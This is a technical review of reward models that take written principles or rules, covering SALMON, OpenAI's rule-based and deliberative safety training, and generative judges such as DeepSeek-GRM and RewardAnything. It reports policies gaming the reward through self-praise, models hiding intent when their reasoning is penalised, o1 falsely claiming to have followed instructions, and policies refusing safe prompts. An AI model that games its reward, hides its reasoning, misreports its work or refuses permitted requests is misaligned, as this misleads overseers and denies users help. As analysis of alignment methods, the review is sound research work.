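The two answers in each SALMON training pair share a prompt and a selection of principles, so the arbitrary zero point of the Bradley–Terry scores can differ between selections of principles as well as between prompts. A trained model may score every answer two points lower under one selection than under another, and that difference would not reflect the quality of the answers.

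Suppose one selection of principles gives answers A and B scores of 3 and 2, and another gives them 1 and 0. A is better by one point under both. If the training code drew a selection separately for each answer, B would beat A in one case out of four, when A got the second selection and B got the first. Such errors cancel out over many updates, but they make each update noisier. In GRPO, they would also affect the standard deviation that the advantages are divided by. SALMON draws its principles per prompt, so that several answers to one prompt can share them.

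In PPO, it also matters whether the value model receives P. If it doesn't, and all four cases are equally common, its best prediction before the answer starts is 1.5. The better answer then gets an advantage of −0.5 under the strict selection, and the worse answer gets 0.5 under the lenient one. If the value model does receive P, it can predict 0.5 for the strict selection and 2.5 for the lenient one, so the better answer's advantage is always 0.5. Giving P to the value model doesn't bias the update, because the draw of P doesn't depend on what the policy writes.

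Sun and colleagues don't say whether their value model received the principles. The reward model's prompt puts the principles after the answer, which suits a model that scores only at the end. But a value model makes a prediction at every token of the answer, and a language model's prediction at one token can't use text that comes later. A developer who reuses the reward model as a value model would therefore have to move the principles ahead of the answer, and the value model would start from weights trained on a different order.

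### Prohibitions added during training

In early experiments, the policy raised its score in three ways that did not improve its answers. It gave high-level advice where the user needed a concrete solution, praised its own answers, and over-educated, for example by adding similar worked examples after solving a mathematics problem. The over-educating looks like an overdone response to the principles, which include being educational and comprehensive.

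The usual remedy for reward hacking is to collect fresh human comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Meta had done this weekly, over five rounds, for LLaMA-2-Chat. Sun and colleagues instead read through the outputs, wrote a prohibition against each pattern, such as "The AI should avoid commenting its own response", and added the prohibitions to the reward model's input without changing its weights. Their template places the prohibitions next to the drawn principles, so they seem to apply to every answer. If the prohibitions were drawn too, each would appear only about a fifth of the time, and self-praise might still earn a higher reward on average.

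The team directly tested how the reward model responds to self-praise. They took pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and added a passage that begins "This response perfectly engages with the instruction". They don't specify which answer they added it to, but it was evidently the worse one, since several models' accuracy fell far below chance. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the better answer.

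| Model and its instructions | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Self-praise pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla reward model, no principles | 71.8 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| SALMON with helpfulness principles | 72.1 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| SALMON with harmlessness principles | 59.2 | 71.2 | 15.0 |
| SALMON with the prohibitions | 69.8 | 66.9 | 89.8 |
| Fine-tuned model asked to pick the more helpful answer | 68.4 | 44.2 | 20.0 |

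With helpfulness principles, SALMON's reward model was much easier to fool than the vanilla model, which was trained only on the borrowed comparisons. The weakness probably came from its labels, because the fine-tuned model in the last row judged the training pairs and was itself fooled by self-praise 80% of the time. The added passage also calls the response "helpful, natural, accurate, and safe", which is close to the wording of the principles. A model that compares answers with a written standard may be especially easy to fool with an answer that claims to meet it.

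The prohibitions raised accuracy on these pairs from 17.3% to 89.8%, while ordinary helpfulness accuracy fell from 72.1% to 69.8%. This is strong evidence that the model follows a prohibition, but weaker evidence that it judges self-praising answers well. The model scores far below 89.8% on the same kind of pair without the passage, so it must often have rejected the praise rather than recognised the worse answer. If the better answer had carried the passage, the same prohibition might well have made the model choose wrongly. Adding the passage to either answer at random would have separated the model's ability to follow the prohibition from its ability to judge the answers.

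The other columns roughly show how far ordinary principles steer the scores. Switching from helpfulness to harmlessness principles raised accuracy on harmlessness pairs by 7 points and lowered it on helpfulness pairs by 13. Meta trained two separate reward models for LLaMA-2 to get a similar trade-off. But even with the harmlessness principles, the model was only about a point more accurate than the vanilla model on harmlessness pairs, so the principles reduced the weight on helpfulness more than they improved the model's ability to spot harm.

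Sun and colleagues call the prohibitions "markedly effective" in training too. They don't report how often the policy praised itself before and after, and they didn't run a reward-model test for the other two habits.

### What the trained policies gained

On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten, Dromedary-2 scored 6.91 before PPO and 7.37 after it. LLaMA-2-Chat scored 6.88. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of Dromedary-2's answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 75% to 84% after PPO. LLaMA-2-Chat did better on AlpacaEval, also judged by GPT-4, where it won 92.7% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model and Dromedary-2 won 88.3%. These scores date from 2023 and are now useful only for checking whether the PPO step had an effect.

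It did, but the principles weren't the only thing in the reward. The fine-tuned judge sometimes failed to pick the more helpful answer, so the team added two bonuses computed by ordinary code. One went to answers in the same language as the prompt. The other depended on length:

bonus = c × (answer length in tokens / 1,024),

with c at 5.0 for general questions and −2.0 for reasoning questions. On a general question, 205 extra tokens are worth one point. If the code added the bonus to raw Bradley–Terry scores, that matches a 73% preference from the reward model, and with β at 0.02 it pays for 50 units of KL divergence. On reasoning questions the negative coefficient discourages long answers, and so does the prohibition on over-educating, which makes it hard to credit the prohibition with any improvement there.

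A length bonus alone can produce much of the gain that people usually attribute to a reward model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran PPO on seven-billion-parameter models with a reward that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. On a question-answering dataset, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for PPO with a learned reward model. On a set of conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were language models, which may favor long answers, but that doesn't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text on the first dataset and won only 48% of the time. Dromedary-2's length bonus could have produced the same improvements as length-only PPO, at least on general questions, so its gain of 0.46 on MT-Bench can't be attributed to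 the principles without a run that leaves the bonus out.

Sun and colleagues also applied SALMON to LLaMA-2-Chat to reduce how often it refused harmless requests. They removed the safety principles and trained for 100 steps. The MT-Bench score rose from 6.88 to 6.95, with all of the gain in the first turn of the conversations. This small gain shows that the method can run on top of a finished RLHF model without obvious damage. MT-Bench doesn't measure false refusals, so the result doesn't show whether they decreased.

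The team came closest to a controlled test of the principles' text when it trained the LLaMA-2 base model for 20 to 50 steps with each of three different lists of principles. It then measured multiple-choice accuracy on HHH Eval, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Helpfulness principles raised the helpfulness score from 90% to 92%, honesty principles raised honesty from 77% to 80%, and harmlessness principles raised harmlessness from 91% to 93%. But the test has only about 60 questions per category, so each gain amounts to one or two questions.

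The harmlessness score also stayed below the 95% that ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-Chat reached. Sun and colleagues suggest that those two models had special safety training, and that the prompts in their own study, which came from ordinary chatbot users, may have been unsuitable for training harmlessness. The second explanation is plausible because a principle about refusing to help build a bomb has no effect on prompts where every answer satisfies it.

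Steering is easier to see when the reward model picks from finished answers. The team had it choose the best of 64 answers under each list of principles. For a request to find a hacking forum on the dark web, the helpfulness principles led it to choose a warning followed by legitimate places to learn cybersecurity. The harmlessness principles led to a short refusal, and the honesty principles to an explanation that the assistant couldn't access the dark web. The team picked these examples by hand, and no human raters judged Dromedary-2.

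Sun and colleagues never trained two policies that differed only in their reward model, with the same starting point, prompts, bonuses and PPO settings. That comparison would be the most useful for someone deciding whether to replace a standard reward model. They had a vanilla reward model, but using it would have changed both the type of reward model and its training data, which didn't include the 9,800 new prompts. A fair control would be a standard reward model trained on the same pairs, with one fixed label per pair from the judge and no principles in the input.

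## 2024: rule scores added to a reward model already in use

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards method adds rule scores to the company's existing reward model, whereas SALMON dropped the standard reward model. Mu and colleagues published the details in 2024, but OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* dates the method's use in the company's safety training to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023.

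The existing reward model was "helpful-only", meaning that people had ranked its training answers purely by how helpful they were. None of the training prompts asked for anything unsafe, so the data gave the model little basis for scoring a refusal above a working bomb recipe. Mu and colleagues wanted to add that preference without collecting new human comparisons every time the safety policy changed.

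The team had already had problems with human comparison data. For self-harm prompts, some annotators favoured answers that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere. In another case, a policy trained with new human safety data refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set. Only a third of the data on safe prompts included a refusal as a bad answer, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data made up 1% of the reward model's training set. The team discovered the problem only after a full PPO run, then added more examples of refusals as bad answers and retrained.

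### Turning a policy into yes-or-no questions

OpenAI's policy assigned each prompt one of three response types. A request for malware called for a hard refusal, meaning a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A message about self-harm called for a soft refusal, which also acknowledges the user's feelings. Safe prompts called for compliance.

The team broke the desired behaviour into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "Response contains a short apology". A fixed language model, the grader, reads the proposition, the prompt and the answer, and outputs yes or no. The training code uses the probability of "yes" as a feature. The grader is therefore a principle-conditioned reward model built by prompting alone. The team labelled 518 answers by hand to refine the grader's prompts, while Sparrow's rule model needed more than 14,000 annotated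 conversations.

Mu and colleagues split up the policy because they found that language models answer narrow questions more accurately than they rate an answer against a long policy. The code then multiplies the relevant probabilities to estimate how likely an answer is to belong to each of five classes: ideal, acceptable but flawed in style, unacceptable, illogical, and disallowed. Hard refusals use 20 features in total, soft refusals 23 and compliance 18. With φ for a feature and w for its weight, the total reward is

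R_tot(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁·φ₁(x, y) + … + w_N·φ_N(x, y).

Scoring an answer involves judging 13 to 18 propositions. If each takes a separate call, a grader about the size of GPT-4 runs up to 18 times per answer, while the standard reward model runs once. The safety set had only about 6,700 prompts, which limited the total computation.

The code also needs the correct response type to choose the features. Automatic labels agreed with human ones on 96% of the prompts labelled for soft refusal, 90% for hard refusal and 85% for compliance. Where the automatic label is wrong, the rules reward the wrong behaviour, even if the grader is accurate.

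### Fitting the weights to the existing model

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to the reward model they planned to use, whereas Sparrow's developers had normalised the two scores. For each safety prompt, they had a helpful-only model write four answers of specified kinds. If the prompt called for a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as judgemental language, and one answer with disallowed content. The policy determines how the four should rank, so nobody had to compare them by hand. The ideal answers also served as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

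The fit minimises a hinge loss, averaged over pairs in which y⁺ should rank above y⁻:

loss = max(0, 1 + R_tot(x, y⁻) − R_tot(x, y⁺)).

The loss is zero when the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one, and otherwise grows with the shortfall. Training changes only the rule weights and leaves the standard reward model frozen. Pairs that have reached the margin no longer affect the weights, while weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, pulls them back towards zero. The rule terms therefore end up roughly as large as they need to be. This fits OpenAI's stated aim of enforcing the safety rules while leaving the standard score to judge qualities such as writing style.

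Suppose the existing model gives an ideal refusal 1.0 and a disallowed answer 2.5. With b for the sum of an answer's rule terms, the margin requires

(1.0 + b_ideal) − (2.5 + b_disallowed) ≥ 1, so b_ideal − b_disallowed ≥ 2.5.

Suppose the grader gives the refusal 0.95 for "ideal" and 0.01 for "disallowed", and gives the other answer 0.02 and 0.96. If "ideal" has a weight of w, "disallowed" has a weight of −w and the other features have a weight of zero, the refusal's rule term is higher by (0.93 + 0.95) × w = 1.88w. The weight w must be at least 1.33.

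If a new reward model doubles the scores to 2.0 and 5.0, the rule terms must differ by 4.0, which requires a weight of 2.13. With the old weight, the disallowed answer would score 0.5 higher than the refusal, and training would push the policy towards it, although both reward models rank the two answers identically. GRPO's normalisation wouldn't fix this because it acts on the total score. The weights have to be refitted whenever the reward model's scale changes.

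Refitting adjusts only about 20 weights per response type and takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Mu and colleagues found that about 300 prompts per category were enough. A developer can also reuse the grader's features, since only the standard scores have changed.

The team also set the weights by hand, giving 1 to ideal answers, 1/3 to acceptable ones, −1/3 to unacceptable or illogical ones and −1 to disallowed ones. The resulting policy refused in the ideal style only 2.9% of the time. Multiplying all the weights by 10 raised this to 67.5%, compared with 76.7% for fitted weights. The small weights separate an ideal refusal from a clumsy one by at most two-thirds of a point, which the standard reward model's score can easily outweigh. Hand-set weights could produce a safer policy, but they generally led to more refusals of safe prompts than fitted weights.

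A good fit still can't guarantee the right ranking throughout training, because it covers only the kinds of answers in the synthetic data. The features are also probabilities, so in the example above a weight of 1.33 can separate two answers by at most 2.66, while the standard score has no such limit. If the policy produces a disallowed answer that the standard model scores at 4.0 while the refusal stays at 1.0, the gap of 3.0 is too large for the rule scores to reverse, and the disallowed answer ranks higher.

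### Testing the total reward before training

Mu and colleagues tested the combined reward on held-out prompts before running any reinforcement learning. They measured the share of comparisons involving an ideal answer in which a worse answer scored higher. On prompts that called for a hard refusal, the helpful-only model's scores didn't separate ideal refusals, poor refusals and disallowed answers, but adding the rule terms put the three in the right order.

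The table shows this error rate for four grader sizes, along with each grader's average accuracy on the hand-labelled propositions.

| Grader | Proposition accuracy | Error, hard refusal | Error, soft refusal | Error, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

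The smallest grader answered more than half of its yes-or-no questions wrong, yet the total reward rarely misranked hard refusals. This is possible because fitting the weights requires only features that differ between good and bad answers, and a feature that is usually wrong can get a negative weight. The test is also easier than it looks because the team had used the rules to check that each synthetic answer had the intended traits, so answers that confused the grader were less likely to be in the test data.

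The accuracy figures can also mislead. On whether an answer contained disallowed content, the extra-small grader scored 7.4% and the small one 92.5%. These add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if one grader nearly always answered yes and the other nearly always answered no. If so, always answering no would be right about 93% of the time, which makes the large grader's 96.9% less impressive. When faults are rare, counting how many a grader catches and how many false alarms it raises is more informative than measuring accuracy.

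Grader size also mattered in training. Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer safe prompts, while safety stayed about the same. A developer who measured only safety could conclude that a small grader was good enough.

### How the trained policies compared

The main experiment compared three large policies trained with PPO. One used only helpfulness data, another added human comparisons about safety, and the third added the rules. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which policy had produced them. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

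| Policy | Answers without unsafe content | Safe prompts not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Training with the rules gave a clearly higher F1 than training with the human safety data. It was also 1.3 points higher than the helpful-only policy's, but with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, that difference is much less certain.

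F1 also treats refusing a safe prompt and giving an unsafe answer as equally bad, which many developers wouldn't accept. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, Meta's Llama Guard classifier rated 98.8% of the human-data policy's answers safe, compared with 95.2% for the rules policy and 85.7% for the helpful-only policy. By that measure, the rules policy gave unsafe answers about four times as often as the human-data policy, but still much less often than the helpful-only policy. If a single unsafe answer would be very damaging, a developer might reasonably choose the human-data policy despite its refusals.

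Mu and colleagues also ran an automatic internal evaluation, which gave F1 scores of 94.4 for the policy trained with rules, 91.1 for the one trained on human safety data and 92.1 for the helpful-only one. The prompts were new, and simple thresholds replaced the fitted weights, but the same grader checked the same propositions as in training. A policy that had learned to exploit the grader's errors would therefore probably score well here too. The rules policy led the helpful-only one by 2.3 points in this evaluation and by 1.3 in the human evaluation, whose figures are more reliable.

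The remaining experiments used smaller policies and the same internal evaluation. One of them separated the effect of the rule reward from that of the synthetic examples used in fine-tuning. Helpful-only PPO reached an F1 of 89.9. Fine-tuning on the synthetic examples, then running PPO without the rules, reached 92.3, and the full method reached 94.1. By this measure, the examples account for more than half of the gain.

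After fine-tuning, the policy refused in the ideal style 56% of the time. PPO with the helpful-only reward model lowered that to 0%, while PPO with rule scores added to that reward model raised it to 77%. Fine-tuning on good examples may therefore not be enough if the reward model in the next stage doesn't reward the same behavior.

The team also added the rules to two reward models that were already too cautious. The rules reduced refusals of safe prompts by 16% with a model trained on human safety data, and by 10% with one trained on outdated safety data, where they also improved safety. This is probably the most useful result for a developer with an existing pipeline, because the rules corrected old reward models without retraining them.

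Another run used a form of routing, in which safety prompts received only the rule reward and all other prompts kept the standard score. Compared with the policy trained on the added scores, this one refused slightly more safe prompts and had a lower F1 (92.7 versus 94.1), though the F1 difference could be noise because each figure has a standard error of almost a point. The standard score may have contributed more than this comparison suggests, since the test checks for refusals and unsafe content and would hardly detect a duller or less complete answer.

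### Deliberative alignment: a judge with the policy in its prompt

In December 2024, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* introduced a different method for the company's o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The method gives a judge model the written safety policy and does not fit weights over separate propositions.

The process starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. For each safety prompt, the code adds the policy text for that prompt's category to the system prompt, so that the model refers to it while reasoning. The judge, which also has the policy, filters the resulting examples. The team then removes the policy text from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the filtered examples, which teaches it to recall the policy without being shown it. In the reinforcement learning stage, the same judge scores new answers. No step requires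 people to write or label answers.

The judge's reward applies to safety-relevant prompts, according to *LLMs之o3*, a Chinese translation of the paper with commentary. OpenAI calls this reward an "additional reward signal", which suggests that other prompts kept their existing rewards.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, explains that the judge sees only the prompt and the final answer during reinforcement learning. The judge does see the chain of thought earlier, when filtering the fine-tuning examples. It is hidden later because a reward based on the reasoning can teach the policy to disguise that reasoning. OpenAI's research on monitoring chains of thought found that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and made models hide their intent.

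This method changes what a developer has to redo after editing a principle. SALMON's chatbot was never shown the principles, but an o-series model has learned the text of the safety policy. If the developer edits only the judge's copy, the model will keep recalling the old version and the reward will penalise it for doing so. It is safer to regenerate the fine-tuning examples too.

OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and at answering harmless prompts. But o1 differed from those models in far more than its judge. OpenAI concluded from ablations, in which it removed parts of the training, that fine-tuning gave the model a strong starting point and reinforcement learning refined its reasoning.

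The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, objects that a model judges its own outputs inside the training loop, so a mistake in the initial setup could grow with each round. Human evaluation happens only outside the loop and may miss problems that people can't easily recognise. Rule Based Rewards also used a model as its grader, but its narrow propositions were easy to check one at a time against human labels, which is harder to do with a single score for compliance with a whole policy.

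A judge that can't see the reasoning also can't tell whether the policy describes that reasoning truthfully. Halstead and Westover tested this by asking models to work through a factorisation program by hand without skipping steps, then say whether they had skipped any. They compared o1 with o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained without the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment. On one version of the prompt, o1-preview falsely claimed to have followed the instructions in 9 of 30 attempts, and o1 did so in all 30. o1 made more false claims on all five versions. This fits their explanation that the judge rewards a convincing false claim. However, o1 may have had other training that o1-preview lacked, and the request was nearly impossible for either model.

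Developers have found it difficult to keep a model's reasoning away from the judge. In 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had scored chains of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss in its ability to monitor the models' reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models. Developers who give a judge the full rollout by default could easily do the same, so they may want to check what text reaches the judge.

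### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's next version, which it used for GPT-5, also changed how the scores are combined. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, kept the basic training process of deliberative alignment but replaced the reward on safety-related prompts with

reward = h · s,

where h is a helpfulness score and s a safety score, both between 0 and 1. The safety score is 0 for a severe violation, 1 for full compliance with the policy, and somewhere in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score can come from doing what the user asked or from offering a safe alternative.

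A dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0. A curt refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and a refusal with useful alternatives might get 0.5. No amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation, so this rule avoids the problem of the standard score becoming larger than the rule terms. An answer with a mild violation can still get a slightly higher reward than the refusal with alternatives. For example, h = 0.9 and s = 0.6 gives 0.54.

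Multiplication also changes which differences in scale matter. Doubling every helpfulness score doubles every reward without changing the ranking, so developers don't have to refit a weight. Adding a constant to every helpfulness score doesn't affect the ranking in a sum, but it can in a product. For example, a Bradley–Terry model, whose zero point is arbitrary, might give a safe refusal −1 and a disallowed answer −0.5. With safety scores of 1 and 0, the products are −1 and 0, so the disallowed answer ranks higher. Developers therefore have to map a standard reward model's scores to a range from 0 to 1 before multiplying, as Sparrow's developers did when they reranked finished replies.

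Yuan and colleagues tested the approach by comparing two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which differed only in their safety training. The new version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe as the old one on other prompts. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives 1 to a bare refusal and 2 to a refusal with safety advice, because the new reward encourages such advice.

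The human evaluation is more convincing because the reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe and 87% of the old version's. But the experiment changed both the fine-tuning examples and the reward, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from multiplying the scores.

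## Early 2025: reward models that read a principle and write out a judgement

SALMON's reward model took principles as input but returned only a score. Between April and June 2025, three teams published generative reward models, which write out a judgement along with the scores. Language models had recently been found to get more answers right when they reason through a problem first, and all three teams applied that idea to judging.

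For a prompt x, answers y₁ to yₙ and a principle P, such a model samples a text C, the critique, and ordinary code extracts the scores from it:

C ~ r( · | x, y₁, …, yₙ, P ), then (s₁, …, sₙ) = extract(C).

Since C is a random sample, a second run can give different scores. A model that writes its judgements can therefore become more accurate if the developer uses more computation for each score. Running a scalar reward model twice adds nothing, because it returns the same number every time.

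### DeepSeek-GRM: a model that writes its own principles

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, introduced DeepSeek-GRM, built on Google's Gemma-2-27B. It reads a prompt and its answers, writes principles for that case, criticises each answer and gives it a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The paper calls this pointwise scoring because each answer gets its own number, but one call covers all the answers, so in practice it works like listwise scoring.

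The team first tested whether principles help a judge. GPT-4o wrote principles for each test example and used them to score the answers, doing this four times per example. The team kept the principles that had led to the right verdict. The table shows accuracy on Chat Hard, a set of difficult chat comparisons, and on a set from IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions.

| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
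|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0% | 57.3% |

Self-written principles made almost no difference, except for Gemma on Chat Hard. Filtered principles helped in all four cases. However, the filter used the answer key for the test examples, so it kept a principle only if it favoured the right answer. The result shows how much a well-chosen principle could help, but a developer scoring new rollouts has no answer key to filter with. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the judge to write better principles.

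In the first of two training stages, an older DeepSeek model wrote three judgements per example. The team discarded the wrong ones, along with any example that the model got right all three times. Some prompts included a hint about which answer was best, and the model sometimes took shortcuts to that answer in its critiques. The new model learned to imitate about 186,000 examples from this stage, mixed with 1.07 million general instruction examples.

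The second stage used GRPO, with the reward model as the policy. The model wrote four judgements for each training example, and each judgement received a reward of 1 if it scored the best answer strictly higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise. If three of the four judgements are right, each of those gets an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so it makes sense to leave out easy examples. The team gave no reward for correct formatting and relied on a KL coefficient of 0.08, the largest of the four it tried, because the model's accuracy tended to collapse on some kinds of example when the coefficient was too small. The two stages took 35 hours on 128 GPUs, or about 4,500 GPU-hours.

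The trained model seems to write better principles. When GPT-4o used them, it scored 78.1% on Chat Hard and 58.3% on IFEval, slightly higher than with the filtered principles. But DeepSeek-GRM reads the answers before it writes its principles, so they may describe the answer it already prefers and lead GPT-4o to the same choice. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards*, a 2026 conference paper, calls this "principle drift" and recommends writing the criteria from the question alone. Without principles, DeepSeek-GRM's average accuracy over four sets of benchmark results fell from 69.9% to 67.5%.

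### Voting over several judgements

The team uses more computation by sampling several judgements of the same answers, shuffling the answers each time, and adding up each answer's scores. Eight judgements on a scale of 1 to 10 give totals between 8 and 80, so ties become rarer.

Average accuracy rose from 67.9% with one sampled judgement to 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. Part of this gain only makes up for accuracy lost to sampling, since a single judgement reaches 69.9% when the model always picks the most likely next token. Compared with that 69.9%, eight sampled judgements add 0.7 points and 32 add 1.1.

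Filtering the judgements with a second reward model helped more. This "meta" model is a scalar model that estimates whether each judgement is correct, and only the higher-scoring half are counted in the vote. Accuracy then reached 72.0% with eight judgements and 72.8% with 32. A training loop would have to hold both models in memory and generate every judgement, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required limits large-scale use in reinforcement learning.

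A scalar model trained from the same base model, with nearly the same preference data, averaged 68.6%, close to DeepSeek-GRM's 69.9%. The scalar model was better on questions with checkable answers (66.7% against 59.8%) but much worse on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness (57.9% against 69.0%). DeepSeek-GRM scored 91.6% on the checkable questions when its prompt included the correct answer. This gives developers who route prompts to different scorers a reason not to send checkable questions to a judge that has no reference answer.

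Every comparison in these benchmarks has one right answer, whatever principle the judge uses, so the benchmarks can't show whether a developer could change DeepSeek-GRM's preferences by supplying a different one.

### R3: a rubric as input

In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that reads a task, one or two answers and a rubric supplied by the developer, then writes an explanation and a verdict. The verdict can be a score from 1 to 5, a choice between two answers, or a true-or-false judgement.

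For supervised fine-tuning, the team sampled 20,000 examples from public datasets and generated rubrics where there were none. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then wrote a judgement for each example, and the team kept the 14,000 judgements that matched the known label.

A 14-billion-parameter version scored 83.5% on RM-Bench, where both answers in a pair come from the same language model and one contains a subtle error. Training without rubrics lowered the score to 76.3%, and training without the written reasoning lowered it to 71.2%. The underlying model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, had scored 81.5% before this training, so teaching it to give verdicts without reasoning made it a worse judge. As in DeepSeek-GRM's tests, the right answer on RM-Bench doesn't depend on the rubric.

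### Building RewardAnything

In June 2025, a team from Peking University, WeChat AI and two other universities released RewardAnything, an eight-billion-parameter model trained to judge by whatever principle it is given. The team wrote 200 principles by hand on content, structure, tone, logic and style. It used 150 for training and kept 50 for RABench, a new benchmark for principle-following.

Ten language models wrote the answers, with instructions to follow the principle. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 then acted as judges. They scored every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the principle, and ranked the answers.

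An algorithm merged the four rankings. It searched each judge's ranking for the longest sequence of answers in which enough judges (three out of four, for example) scored each answer at least as high as the next. It put the remaining answers at the bottom of the list and took the final scores from the judge whose ranking supplied the sequence.

This can turn a disagreement about one pair of answers into an error in another pair that nobody disputed. Suppose four judges rank answers A, B, C and D, and agree on every pair except B and C, where they split two against two. The longest sequence is A, B, D, so C is left over. The pseudocode in *RewardAnything* puts C last, below D, even though all four judges preferred C to D.

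The process gave about 4,000 training lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs. The team then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. For each list the model wrote 20 judgements, each with reasoning, scores and a ranking, and earned

reward = 0.15 × format + 0.85 × accuracy.

The format score checks for reasoning, valid structure, a score for each answer, and a ranking that agrees with the scores. Once all 20 judgements pass these checks, the format score no longer affects the advantages.

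The accuracy score has four parts. The first is based on rank correlation and on whether the model finds the best answers. The second gives partial credit for scores close to the judges' scores. The third compares the overall spread of scores, which discourages the model from giving every answer a 3 or a 4 and so leaving a later GRPO run with little training signal. The fourth penalises reversed pairs in proportion to the gap between their scores.

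The penalty matters because rank correlation counts all reversals equally. If the judges gave A, B and C scores of 5, 2 and 1, swapping A with B reverses a gap of 3, while swapping B with C reverses a gap of 1. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, is 0.33 in both cases. DeepSeek-GRM's reward would be −1 for the first mistake and 1 for the second, because it depends only on which answer is ranked first.

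The training settings limited the input to 2,048 tokens, which had to hold the principle, the prompt and all the answers. With ten answers, that leaves about 200 tokens for each. Anyone scoring groups of long rollouts would be using the model well outside the lengths it trained on.

### What the benchmark scores measure

The team built RABench in the same way as the training data, using the other 50 principles and different prompts. Two human annotators then checked each ranking, and the team kept only those that both considered valid. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

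The two annotators agreed in 89% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, which corrects for chance agreement. If they were about equally strict, these figures imply that both accepted about 79% of the rankings, so roughly a fifth of the merged rankings would have failed the check. The training lists had no such check, so a similar share of them may be wrong.

The table shows accuracy on RABench and RM-Bench. The hard part of RM-Bench pairs a correct, concise answer with a wrong one that is longer or better formatted.

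| Model | RABench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard part |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9% | 86.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 77.4% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% | 73.6% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 71.3% | 75.0% | 74.4% |
| FsfairX, a standard reward model | 71.4% | 71.7% | 52.8% |

On RABench, RewardAnything nearly matches GPT-4.1, a general model that is probably much larger. But GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini helped write the answer key, and RewardAnything learned from the same four judges. Its 81.9% is partly a measure of how well it imitates them. The human check removed rankings that looked wrong, but the annotators were reacting to a finished ranking and didn't produce their own, so a bias they shared with the judges, or simply didn't notice, would remain. (Gemini's low scores on both benchmarks may reflect outputs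 that the code couldn't read, since it was one of the judges too.)

FsfairX also does surprisingly well for a model that was never trained to follow principles. This is likely because all the answers in a list were written to follow the same principle, so the stronger language models probably wrote answers that were better both by that principle and in general. A stricter test would have the reward model judge the same answers under two opposing principles and check whether its verdict changes. Personalized RewardBench, a 2026 benchmark, comes closer to this. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), it tests whether a reward model follows a particular user's rubric when the answers are of similar overall quality. Human labels would also help. *RLBFF* (2025) introduced PrincipleBench, which uses 487 samples with labels on which all three annotators agreed.

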